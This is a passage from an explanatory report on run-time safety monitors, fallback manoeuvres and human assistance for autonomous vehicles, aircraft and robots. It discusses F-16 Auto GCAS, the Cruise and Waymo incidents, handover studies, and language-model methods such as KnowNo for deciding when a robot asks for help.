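| Shield | A safety rule and one of the methods above to enforce it | The same as the method it uses |

### Several dangers at once

The standards body ASTM has turned these ideas into a standard, F3269, for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues report that the first edition was based on the Simplex architecture and that the second also allows other kinds of filter. The standard covers designs with several recovery functions. A drone might have separate functions for avoiding the ground, avoiding other aircraft and staying out of no-fly zones.

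A drone could trigger two safety monitors at once. One solution is to deal with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, but the drone might then enter a no-fly zone while climbing away from the ground. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs much more to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify individually, although the component that chooses between them is harder to verify.

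### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the student's aircraft level and pulled its nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

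Auto GCAS is a look-ahead monitor with a human as the main controller. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over at the last moment when the recovery would still work. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. A single simple manoeuvre is easier to verify, and pilots already know this one from training.

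The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service in 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of the Israeli division of Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that 75 per cent of F-16 deaths result from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these.

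Auto GCAS's developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. This ranking makes sense because pilots will not use a system they distrust. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

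To define an "unnecessary" recovery, engineers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From this, the engineers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety buffers, but it gives less protection.

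Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours during one test programme. According to DefenceTalk, engineers later adjusted the path predictions, altitude buffers and recoveries to increase protection and reduce nuisance activations. The published totals count saves but not unnecessary pull-ups in service, so they are better evidence of the system's benefits than of its drawbacks.

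The 1.5-second limit also restricts how much error the monitor can allow for. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft was losing at least 900 feet per second on average, or about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. If errors in position, terrain height and the predicted recovery could add up to more than that, no setting would both guarantee a recovery and meet the nuisance limit.

### When the monitor's picture is wrong

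All these guarantees depend on the monitor having the right information about the current state and a model that correctly predicts what happens next. If either is wrong, the vehicle can crash even when the mathematics is correct.

If the main controller and the monitor share a sensor, one wrong reading can cause both to make the wrong decision. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the usual Simplex arrangement, in which both controllers receive all the necessary sensor data. Suppose the obstacle in the braking example is 20 metres away, but the car's only distance sensor reads 60 metres. The main controller keeps driving at 15 metres per second. The monitor calculates that the car needs 31.5 metres, compares this with the 60-metre reading, and lets the main controller continue. Both programs work as designed, so verifying them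 more thoroughly would not help.

Fighter aircraft may have a similar weakness. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared during a night mission. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had described a fault in the mission computer that kept him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, and Taiwan's air force asked the United States to speed up its installation. But in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor argued that the same fault would have stopped Auto GCAS from working, because it takes data from the mission computer.

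Auto GCAS must not activate when equipment it relies on has failed. This rule prevents a wrong manoeuvre, such as rolling upside down and pulling towards the ground, but it leaves the pilot unprotected. It also works only if the aircraft detects the failure. AFRL says Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, so a false but plausible GPS position could make it check the flight path against the wrong terrain.

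Giving a monitor the power to overrule everything else also makes its errors more dangerous, because if its data is bad, it can cause an accident that the main controller would have avoided. The stall protection on Qantas Flight 72 did this when it acted on a false angle of attack.

The model of the vehicle can be wrong too. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a system moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. If worn brakes slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, it needs 45 metres to stop. If the monitor starts the safety manoeuvre 30 metres from the obstacle, the car will hit it at about 9.5 metres per second.

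The same problem applies to models of other road users. In Phoenix, a monitor that used Waymo's prediction of the towed pickup's path could have approved the same mistake. A reachability check that allowed for every movement the pickup could physically make would not have needed a correct prediction, but a car this cautious might be unable to drive in traffic.

### Allowing for sensing errors

Hobbs and colleagues show how a monitor can allow for disturbances such as wind, but their robust filter still starts from a known state. To allow for sensing errors, the monitor has to check every state consistent with its measurements and choose its action for the worst one.

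Suppose the distance sensor can read up to 2 metres too high and the speed sensor up to 0.5 metres per second too low. When the car measures 15 metres per second, its true speed could be 15.5, so it may need about 31.8 metres to stop. It may also travel 1.55 metres before the next check. Adding the possible 2-metre distance error gives a threshold of about 35.3 metres, compared with 31.5 for perfect sensors. The original guarantee holds again with this threshold if the errors stay within those limits.

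Engineers rarely have absolute limits on the errors of a learned vision system, but conformal prediction can provide limits that hold with a chosen probability. At ten checks a second, a limit that holds 99.9 per cent of the time would fail about 36 times an hour. Most failures would be harmless because the road ahead is usually clear, but fog or low sun could cause several in a row when the car is close to something.

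Research from 2026 has begun to account for such changing errors in safety guarantees. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* combines a learned monitor with limits that adapt as errors appear. This approach suits gradual changes better than sudden ones. *When Environments Shift* widens the margins in advance, which can protect the system from the start, but only against differences no larger than the developers allowed for.

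If the perception software misses an obstacle entirely, a wider margin or a better distance estimate does not help, because the monitor has no distance to correct. A separate, simpler sensor offers more protection. In Tempe, where the radar had detected the woman, a monitor that tracked any solid object near the car's path would not have needed to classify her. It would also have reacted to many harmless objects, the kind of false alarm Uber was trying to avoid.

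## What the system does when it cannot continue

When a safety controller takes over, it needs a safe state to put the machine in. Stopping was safe in the braking examples, but it may not be on a level crossing, in a smoke-filled tunnel or in rising water. Designers therefore prepare several fallbacks, each of which works only if the system has certain information. The mishaps in this table are invented.

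| Fallback | What the system has to know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return inside the operating limits | Which way conditions improve, and whether the way there is clear | A submersible rises to its permitted depth and hits a diver |
| Slow down | Whether a lower speed reduces this particular danger | A lorry runs into a car that slows for no visible reason |
| Stop in place | Whether this is a safe place to stop | A car stops on a level crossing |
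| Pull over | Which lane it is in, and whether the space around it is clear | A car turns across a cyclist |
| Enter a safe mode | Which basic functions still work | An underwater robot waits in a shipping lane |
| Continue with reduced function | Which parts are faulty | A car switches off a good camera and keeps using a bad one |

### The minimal risk condition

For road vehicles, the usual aim of a fallback is a *minimal risk condition*. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) says the term covers both where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

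The best condition depends on the fault and the place. In BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road might move to the hard shoulder, stop gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies the manoeuvres that lead to such a condition and sets minimum requirements for the two simplest, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. A straight stop needs the least information because the car does not have to find its lane, but on a bend it can take the car out of its lane. A car travelling at 25 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared takes 78 metres to stop. If it goes straight on a bend with a radius of 800 metres, it ends up about 3.8 metres to one side of its original path, which is more than the width of many lanes.

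A car therefore needs several possible minimal risk conditions, ranked in order of preference. *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (2021) argues for such hierarchies because systems can degrade in many ways. The following example shows why one fixed choice would not suit every fault. A car on a motorway develops a fault 5 kilometres before an exit and half a kilometre before a usable stretch of hard shoulder. Help takes 40 minutes to arrive. The chance of a crash is 0.5 in a million for each minute on the shoulder and 20 in a million for each minute in a traffic lane. Parking beyond the exit carries no risk. The table gives the total chance of a crash, per million such events, for three levels of fault.

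| Fault | Crash risk per km driven | Drive to the exit | Use the shoulder | Stop in lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 | 10 | 21 | 800 |
| Serious | 20 | 100 | 30 | 800 |
| Nearly blind | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,020 | 800 |

As the fault gets worse, the best choice changes from driving to the exit, to stopping on the shoulder, to stopping in the lane. But the car has to judge how impaired it is, and the fault may affect that judgement. A nearly blind car that diagnosed a minor fault would head for the exit and face more than 12 times the risk it would face by stopping at once.

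### Who bears the risk and who accepts it

In their SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues use the broader term *minimum risk strategy* for how a system should respond outside its operating limits to keep safety risk as low as possible. The strategy need not end in a stop. Activity 25 requires developers to define and justify it. Often the safest response is to return inside the limits, as when a submersible that has sunk too deep rises again. A car in extreme weather cannot change the weather, so it needs another plan. If no single action suits every case, the strategy may be a set of principles or behaviours.

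Activity 26 requires evidence that the system will follow the strategy in operation, but such evidence does not show whether the strategy is good. For example, a car can pass every test of its pull-over manoeuvre and still pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

The strategy also depends on which risks people are prepared to accept. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who bear a risk are often not the ones who decide whether it is acceptable. For example, the engineers who design and build an automated car make that decision, but its occupants and other road users bear the risk. The guidance therefore asks developers to record and communicate the basis for that decision.

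"Minimum risk" does not specify whose risk the system should minimise. In the motorway illustration, stopping in the lane endangers following drivers, while driving on nearly blind also endangers people further along the road. A passenger might prefer one and a following motorcyclist the other. Minimising total expected harm treats everyone equally, but it can still put much of the danger on people who never agreed to it. Documenting this choice lets others see it, but does not give people like the motorcyclist a say in it.

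### Machines with no safe "off"

Most cars will stop if the motor is switched off and the brakes are applied. An aeroplane needs air flowing over its wings to stay up, so without an engine it has to descend to keep up its speed. For example, if it glides 15 metres forward for every metre it descends, an aeroplane 3,000 metres up could reach a landing place within 45 kilometres in still air. A quadcopter cannot glide, so if its motors stop at 50 metres, it hits the ground in little more than three seconds.

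A ship without power stays afloat, but it can lose its steering while momentum, wind and current keep it moving. If it drifts at 1 metre per second towards rocks 3 kilometres away, the crew have 50 minutes to restart the engine, get a tow or find water shallow enough to anchor in. Aircraft and ships therefore need fallbacks that keep some functions running, usually for a limited time. A drone with five minutes of battery left can hover while it waits for instructions, but if it has to land, it must save enough charge to do so.

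Spacecraft can often wait much longer. A satellite may lose contact with the ground for long periods, for example during an eclipse, so it has to deal with some failures alone. It can enter a *safe mode*, in which it stops its normal work and protects its basic functions. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the satellite turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and listens for commands. This gives engineers time to find the fault.

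Even in safe mode, a system needs some awareness of its surroundings. Losing its orientation can send a satellite into safe mode, yet it still has to find the sun to recharge. A simple sun sensor that does not depend on the main navigation software would help. An underwater robot in safe mode must not endanger ships or people, and an automated car has to protect both its occupants and those around it.

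### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car moved right and braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then drove forward again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She suffered serious injuries.

The car was carrying out a fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem chose how the car responded to a crash, based on who else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. This time the software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact and chose to pull over.

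Cruise later published the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired to investigate. Before the first collision, the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle. After the impact, it misinterpreted the scene, which gave it a wrong reason to move. A mapping error also contributed, because the software did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane and so misjudged where the car needed to go.

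Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, since a stationary car blocks traffic and may cause another crash. But moving when it should have stayed put can do far more harm than the reverse. If, for illustration, the harm of blocking the lane is 1 and the harm of dragging a person is 10,000, the car should move only if it is more than 99.99 per cent sure that nobody is underneath. Which side of the car was hit is weak evidence for that. Cruise does not mention a separate check for a person under the car in either of its accounts.

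Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen again once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of test driving would have had at most about a 10 per cent chance of producing one. Cruise recalled 950 driving systems, and the affected software dated back to October 2021. Cruise said its corrected software would have kept the car stationary.

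### The Waymo flood recall

A Waymo car that drove into floodwater in April 2026 used slowing down as its fallback. Slowing down is a good response to many kinds of doubt. At half the speed, a car has a quarter of the kinetic energy and more time to react. But slowing down doesn't change the depth of the water, so it helps only if the car uses the extra time to measure the depth or turn back.

Stopping short of the water would also have been risky because of traffic behind. Under the illustrative figures given earlier for a fast motorway lane, the car should have continued only if it estimated a more than 90 per cent chance of getting through. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA does not give the car's estimate.

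Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten the operating limits of the recalled vehicles. This makes a car less likely to have to decide whether water is too deep, but it also means some loss of service. It is a reasonable stopgap for flooding caused by weather, but it cannot keep a car away from a burst water main that nobody has reported.

A fallback starts when the system has reason to doubt its picture of the world, but the system still has to use that picture to choose and carry out the fallback. In the Cruise collision, a wrong classification led directly to the wrong manoeuvre.

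Designers can reduce this dependence by preferring fallbacks that need little information. After a collision, for example, a car could stay still until a separate sensor or a person confirms that the space beneath it is clear. A sensor under the car would not rely on the main software's estimate of where the impact occurred. This preference has limits, because a car stopped on a level crossing also needs information about approaching trains.

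### Composing a fallback at run time

Cruise's engineers had decided on the car's possible responses before the collision. In an unknown situation, every prepared response may be unsuitable, or the system may have no rule for choosing between them. Researchers have begun to use foundation models in such situations, because the models' broad training may cover things that a robot's designers never considered. These models can be too slow for a moving robot, which has to stay safe while it waits for an answer.

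Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) addressed the delay in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* with a two-stage method called AESOP. The fast stage uses a language model to turn a description of the scene into a vector, then compares that vector with vectors from normal operation. If the scene is unusual, the slow stage uses a generative language model to determine whether the anomaly matters and which fallback to use.

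During the wait, the robot's planner keeps every fallback within reach. If the model needs *K* time steps to answer, the planner looks for one set of commands that works for all the fallbacks:

for every fallback *i*, a feasible path begins with *u*₁, …, *u*_K and ends in safe region *i*

Suppose a drone has enough battery to fly another 100 metres before landing. It is flying at 5 metres per second away from two empty roofs, one 60 metres behind it and the other 85 metres behind it. After one second, it has 95 metres of range left and the second roof is 90 metres away. After two seconds, it has 90 metres of range left and the second roof is 95 metres away, so it can no longer reach that roof. If the language model takes two seconds to answer, the planner must make the drone slow down or turn as soon as the fast stage raises an alarm.

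The researchers found that the fast stage detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned about each scene, even when it used fairly small language models. They also applied the method to quadcopters and simulated driving. The planner can guarantee that two roofs stay within reach, but not that the language model will choose the right one. If the cameras miss people standing on a roof, the description will omit them too.

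AESOP chooses from fallbacks its designers supplied, whereas FORTRESS, described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), finds its own. During normal operation, FORTRESS occasionally uses foundation models that handle both images and text to anticipate possible failures and identify places where the robot could go. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system quickly plans a path to one of those places. It also works out which areas to avoid because of what is in or near them, such as the space above people, even if nothing physically blocks the way.

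In tests on synthetic examples and data from a real four-legged robot, FORTRESS classified situations as safe or unsafe more accurately than slow reasoning models queried on the spot. It also improved safety and planning success in simulated city flights and on a real quadcopter.

Doing the slow reasoning in advance removes much of the delay, but the answer can go out of date. A roof that was empty a minute ago may now have workers on it, so the robot has to check again on the way. It also needs a monitor to start the fallback. A fallback that fits the scene is probably better for a delivery drone above a city than a fixed order to land straight down. Staying still after a car has hit someone requires much less interpretation of the scene.

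### Fallback in the UN regulation

Regulators must set rules for fallbacks without knowing every situation in which a vehicle will need one. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the regulation on vehicle approval, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, it will count as adopted and take effect.

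The new rules use the term *mitigated risk condition*. In May 2026, drafters were still replacing the older wording. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, records a proposal to change "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table. "Mitigated" seems more accurate, since a vehicle can reduce a risk without being able to show that it reduced it as much as possible.

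According to the summary of proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how. Under this guidance, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. It could stop in its lane, stop on the shoulder, leave the motorway or drive to the nearest parking space. This freedom suits the motorway illustration, where the best choice depended on the fault, but manufacturers have to justify their choice in the safety case.

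In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering association SAE proposed clarifying that a vehicle must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving its operational design domain. This applies whether or not its system relies on a person who is ready to take over.

Reporting rules are less strict. Manufacturers must report some failures to reach a mitigated risk condition, but SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that this duty does not cover a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, which the regulation does not define. Nor does it cover conflicts with other road users on the way there. A car that drags someone while pulling over could therefore count as having completed its fallback, although the injury would probably trigger a report under another heading. This gap matters more for near misses during a fallback, which could reveal the same fault before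 anyone is hurt.

An early 2026 draft of the companion global regulation addressed the Cruise problem more directly by requiring a car to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that this seemed to assume that such an agent would be close by, when emergency response times vary widely. The objection is reasonable for a car stopped on a remote road or a level crossing. But a car can meet the requirement without classifying the impact correctly, and the requirement would have kept the Cruise car still.

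In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom asks how to define the mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk and what a vehicle must do after reaching it. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group want a vehicle to fall back to this condition if there is too little time to hand control to a person. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on possible topics for voluntary guidance, including behaviour after a crash.

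The UK's question about what happens next matters because a stopped vehicle can itself become a hazard. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, stationary Waymo cars blocked traffic at junctions where the lights had failed. Drivers can usually pass one stopped car, but a shared cause can stop many cars at once and block the roads that rescuers need.

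## Asking a human for help

A machine that has stopped because its software cannot resolve a situation often needs a person's help to continue. In a *handover*, someone on board takes the controls. In *remote driving*, someone elsewhere steers and brakes over a radio link. In *remote advice*, someone elsewhere answers a question or suggests a route, but the machine still drives itself.

| Arrangement | Who drives | What the person needs | How it can go wrong |
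|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | Person on board | Time to understand the traffic | The person acts before understanding the scene |
| Remote driving | Person elsewhere | A fast, steady video link | The person reacts to an old picture |
| Remote advice | The machine | A clear view and time to answer | The answer is wrong or comes too late |

### Handing over to a person on board

Hawkins and colleagues accept handover as a way to reduce risk outside the operating limits, but they warn of problems. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them, as the Tempe crash showed, and they lose skill through lack of practice. A person who misunderstands what the system is doing may override a safe action. If it is unclear who has authority, the person and the system might both act or both fail to act.

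The person also needs time. Hawkins and colleagues mention that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering. That figure matches a simulator experiment in *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), which reports results from 37 drivers on a 70 mph motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for at least 10 seconds. Each time, the driver had control for about a minute.

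After taking over from the automation, drivers made few steering corrections for the first 10 seconds, then a great many, and their steering steadied after 35 to 40 seconds. They steered better after the timed handovers, which they could anticipate. Switching the automation off when drivers looked away taught some of them to watch the road, and about half had learned to keep the automation on by the third time it switched off. But under this rule, drivers also got control when they were paying least attention.

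In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested drivers in a simulated emergency. The drivers sat in a BMW simulator and did a distracting task on a screen while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The vehicle in front hid a crash blocking their lane until an alarm sounded, either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would reach the crash. The results cover 28 of these drivers and 13 others who drove manually throughout.

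With 5 seconds' warning, the distracted drivers began to brake after 2.1 seconds on average and to steer after 2.3. With 7 seconds' warning, they began to brake after 3.1 seconds and to steer after 3.7. Their manoeuvres were rough, with peak accelerations two to three times those of the manual drivers. Only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so a vehicle in the blind spot could have caused a collision.

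The two experiments are consistent, because one measured the time to a first deliberate action and the other the time to steady steering. A driver can brake within about two seconds and still drive badly for half a minute. Neither group of drivers was typical. The Leeds drivers had already used the automation in two earlier studies. Gold's drivers were BMW employees, most of them young, and the researchers had told them the system was flawless.

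Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite a review that argued that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the population, and found that drivers took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer when not under time pressure.

At 120 km/h, a car travels 233 metres in 7 seconds and almost 1.2 kilometres in 35. It can warn the driver 35 seconds before a limit it can predict from a map, such as the end of a motorway, but rarely that long before something its sensors have to detect. It therefore needs to handle the first half-minute of a sudden hazard itself.

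### Remote driving and remote advice

A remote driver always sees the road after a slight delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves 5.4 metres at 40 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive at a maximum of 10 mph.

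Waymo's remote staff normally only give its cars advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they respond when a car requests information rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car can reject their suggestions. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that, as an exception, a response team based in the United States could move a stopped car.

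Delay matters less for advice, because the car keeps reacting to its surroundings. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The senator's report says that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous.

Wrong advice is a more serious problem. The NTSB found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous suggestions, but that is weak protection in such cases, because a car asks for help when its software cannot decide alone. The companies all refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

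### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go and wait for an answer.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

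Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported after a public hearing on 2 March 2026 that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cautions that some of the long stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way.

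*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car had blocked its route. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

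Before the surge, at 2:20 pm, the first fire crew to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo car out of the way. SFMTA received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, so ending new rides did not quickly clear the streets. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and considers its count incomplete because staff put emergencies before paperwork.

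The power cut overloaded the lines for passengers on the same evening as those for cars and emergency services. One passenger told Fortune (2025) that he gave up on customer support after about three minutes and got out of his stationary car.

### Waymo and its critics

Waymo explained that a cautious rule from its early days no longer suited a large fleet. At the hearing, its staff also said that the electricity company had been too optimistic about when it would restore power, and that Waymo usually lets passengers finish their trips. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo accepted full responsibility for the poor communication with the city.

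Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information about the situation. A Waymo director told Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, that these cars then do not need to contact remote assistance at dark lights. SFCTA adds that Waymo gave hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Waymo declined to say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

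Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The timing largely supports him, since most of the cars seem to have handled dark traffic signals until too many sent help requests at once. He told Reuters, in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail, that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

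In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects to where the cars waited. He says a system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in the category of automation that relies on a person to take over. He also noticed Waymo cars blocking one another, so helpers may need to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car separately could miss that order.

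Waymo told the regulator that the episode raised no safety or reliability issues to address in the current rule-making. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars can handle dark signals, but not that the company can handle a city-wide emergency. Waymo's new regional alert deals with one foreseeable question. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, broken roads and evacuation routes, and the radio network that carries their requests might be down. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet does, and joint exercises to test them.

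### When every car asks at once

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how quickly such a backlog forms. Suppose 30 helpers each answer one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends 10 requests a minute, so the helpers have plenty of spare time. If a power cut raises the rate to 45 a minute, the queue grows by 15 a minute. After 20 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait about 10 minutes.

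The delay continues after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 10 a minute, the helpers can reduce the queue by only 20 a minute, so clearing it takes another 15 minutes. By then, the waiting cars may have blocked others that did not need help.

A fleet's average demand for help is a poor guide to how many helpers it needs, because unexpected events are correlated across its cars. If requests were independent and averaged 10 a minute, more than 30 would arrive in the same minute only about once in 24 years. But a power cut leads hundreds of cars to request help with the same problem in the same hour. The shortage of helpers is then a common-cause failure, because the same event leaves the cars unable to decide what to do and removes their backup.

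Hiring 15 more helpers would only stop the queue from growing, and they would have little to do on most days. An early alert is a cheaper way to help. If it lets the company react after 5 minutes instead of 20, 75 cars will be waiting instead of 300. If the company can then cut requests from 45 to 15 a minute by answering the common question for the whole fleet, the queue will shrink by 15 cars a minute. But one wrong answer would affect every car that receives it.

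### Robots that ask only when unsure

A fleet also needs fewer helpers if each machine asks only when it has good reason to. An influential method for this is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed for robots that use a language model to plan. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. KnowNo works as follows:

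1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option above a threshold, which the developers set by conformal prediction from examples with known answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

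For a task with several steps, the developers calibrate on the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. The guarantee then covers the whole task instead of each step separately.

*ENCP* (2026) applies a related method to a simulated agent that follows written directions. It reports that with ordinary conformal prediction, sets that should have contained the right move 90 per cent of the time did so only 85.4 per cent of the time. The new method reached 96.5 per cent, but its sets contained 6.7 moves on average instead of 2.6. Developers can limit the number of questions by having the agent ask for help only when the set is larger than a chosen size.

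| Test | Success without help | Success with help | Decisions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, robot arm sorting toy food | 38% | 74% | 58% |
| KnowNo, mobile robot in a kitchen | 51% | 76% | 67% |
| ENCP, asks if more than 15 moves remain | 71.2% | 76.9% | 6.4% |
| ENCP, asks if more than 8 remain | 71.2% | 91.1% | 32.3% |
| ENCP, asks unless exactly one remains | 71.2% | 98.8% | 68.7% |

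KnowNo's robots asked often, partly because Ren and colleagues made the instructions ambiguous on purpose. A simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities needed help on 72 per cent of decisions in the sorting test and 81 per cent in the kitchen to succeed about as often. In the ENCP tests, each percentage point increase in how often the agent asked for help raised its success rate by about 0.9 points at first, but only 0.2 at the end. These results also overstate how reliable human help is, because the simulator always gave the agent the correct move.

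KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, that the written description of the scene is right and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, 87 per cent of the plans were correct but only 76 per cent of the tasks succeeded. As with other uses of conformal prediction, the guarantee can also fail in an unknown situation, and a robot that is confident in a single wrong action will not ask for help.

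Whether a question is worth asking depends on more than the robot's uncertainty. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot by dividing its accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 70 per cent of the time without asking scores 0.70, while one that is right 90 per cent of the time with three questions every ten steps scores 0.69. The score treats all mistakes as equally bad, so this ranking may be sensible for fetching cups but not for deciding which bowl goes in the microwave, where a mistake could do more harm.

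A robot can instead estimate whether help would improve its performance. The method in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) predicts how well a robot will do alone and with assistance, so that it can ask only when assistance is likely to be useful. The usefulness of assistance can depend on the operator's expertise as well as the robot's difficulties.

The person may also refuse. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot estimates how likely its human partner is to help. After two refusals in a row, the estimate fell to 5 per cent. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80 per cent. If the estimate is too high, the robot pesters people, and if it is too low, the robot attempts tasks that it usually fails.

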